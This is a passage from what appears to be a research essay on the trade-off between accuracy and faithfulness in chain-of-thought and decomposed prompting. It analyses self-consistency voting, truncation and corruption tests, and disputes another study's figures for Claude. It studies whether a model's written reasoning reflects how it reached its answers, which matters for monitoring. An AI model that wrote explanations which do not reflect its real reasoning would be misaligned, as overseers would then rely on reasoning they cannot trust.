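| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 0.26 | 86%, 0.21 | 83%, 0.22 |

Taking a vote among five chains raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 12 points but barely moved the score. This makes sense because the model wrote each chain separately, and the vote only determined which answer to report. A winning chain shown to a user may explain how the model reached that answer once, but it will not show that the answer was chosen by a vote.

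Mehta interprets Claude's results as overthinking, in which writing several chains makes the model doubt correct answers. But the model cannot see the other chains when it writes one, so asking for more of them should not change the average score. The figures are also hard to reconcile. With one chain, 73% of Claude's answers matched its direct answers and 78% were right, so at least 51% of the direct answers must have been right. With five chains, only 11% matched. If about three quarters of those chains were right, at most about 37% of the direct answers were right. The two shares of correct direct answers should be nearly the same, because the problems and the prompt for direct answers did not change and Mehta had turned off random sampling for that prompt. No whole number of correct answers out of 100 gives 74.3%, either. An error in collecting or reading the replies seems more likely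 than a real increase in faithfulness.

### When the trade-off is real

A real trade-off can arise because a model that follows its written steps also follows the mistakes in them. Suppose the model would correctly answer from memory that The Shins formed before Paramore, but in a separate context it gives 2006 as the year The Shins formed. If it relies on that subanswer, it gets the question wrong. Removing the subanswer would restore the right answer, so a truncation test would correctly find that the model had used it. The mistake therefore lowers accuracy and raises the faithfulness score. Telling the model to defer to its subanswers, as the recomposition prompt did, should strengthen both effects.

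Separate contexts can also lower accuracy without improving the explanation. An unclear subquestion, such as the one about "those pests", can lead to a vague or wrong subanswer. A clearer subquestion could improve both the answer's accuracy and the explanation, so this loss results from faulty decomposition rather than from faithfulness.

In the 2023 results, planted mistakes changed the answer 19.1 percentage points more often with CoT decomposition than with CoT. A difference in accuracy cannot explain this gap, because the two methods were almost equally accurate.

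The comparison between the two decomposed formats is less clear. Factored decomposition was 3.8 points less accurate than CoT decomposition, and it scored 4.9 points higher on corruption and 8.8 points higher on truncation. If the two formats got the same questions right except for that 3.8%, and any edit changed the extra wrong answers, those answers could add up to 3.8 points to each score. That would account for most of the corruption gap but less than half of the truncation gap. The formats probably disagreed on more questions, so this calculation is only a guide. Comparing them on questions that both answered correctly would be a better check.

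NSG could help settle this, because unstable answers tend to raise scores on the corruption test but lower NSG. If factored decomposition did better than CoT on both, instability would be an unlikely explanation. Neither Mayne and colleagues nor Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested a decomposition prompt.

Accuracy and reliance on written steps do not have to rise or fall together. If its scores can be trusted, Kimi-K2.5 became far more accurate when it wrote out steps, even though its answers hardly seemed to depend on any single step. Decomposition now often adds little accuracy for the strongest models, so explanation quality may become the main reason to use it.

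Whether more faithful explanations are worth a loss of accuracy depends on the task. Compared with CoT, factored decomposition lost the most accuracy on OpenBookQA (5.3 points), where planted mistakes also changed far fewer answers than on the other benchmarks. It lost 4.3 points on HotpotQA and 4.0 on StrategyQA, but it was still more accurate than direct answers on both, and the model's answers depended more on its written reasoning.
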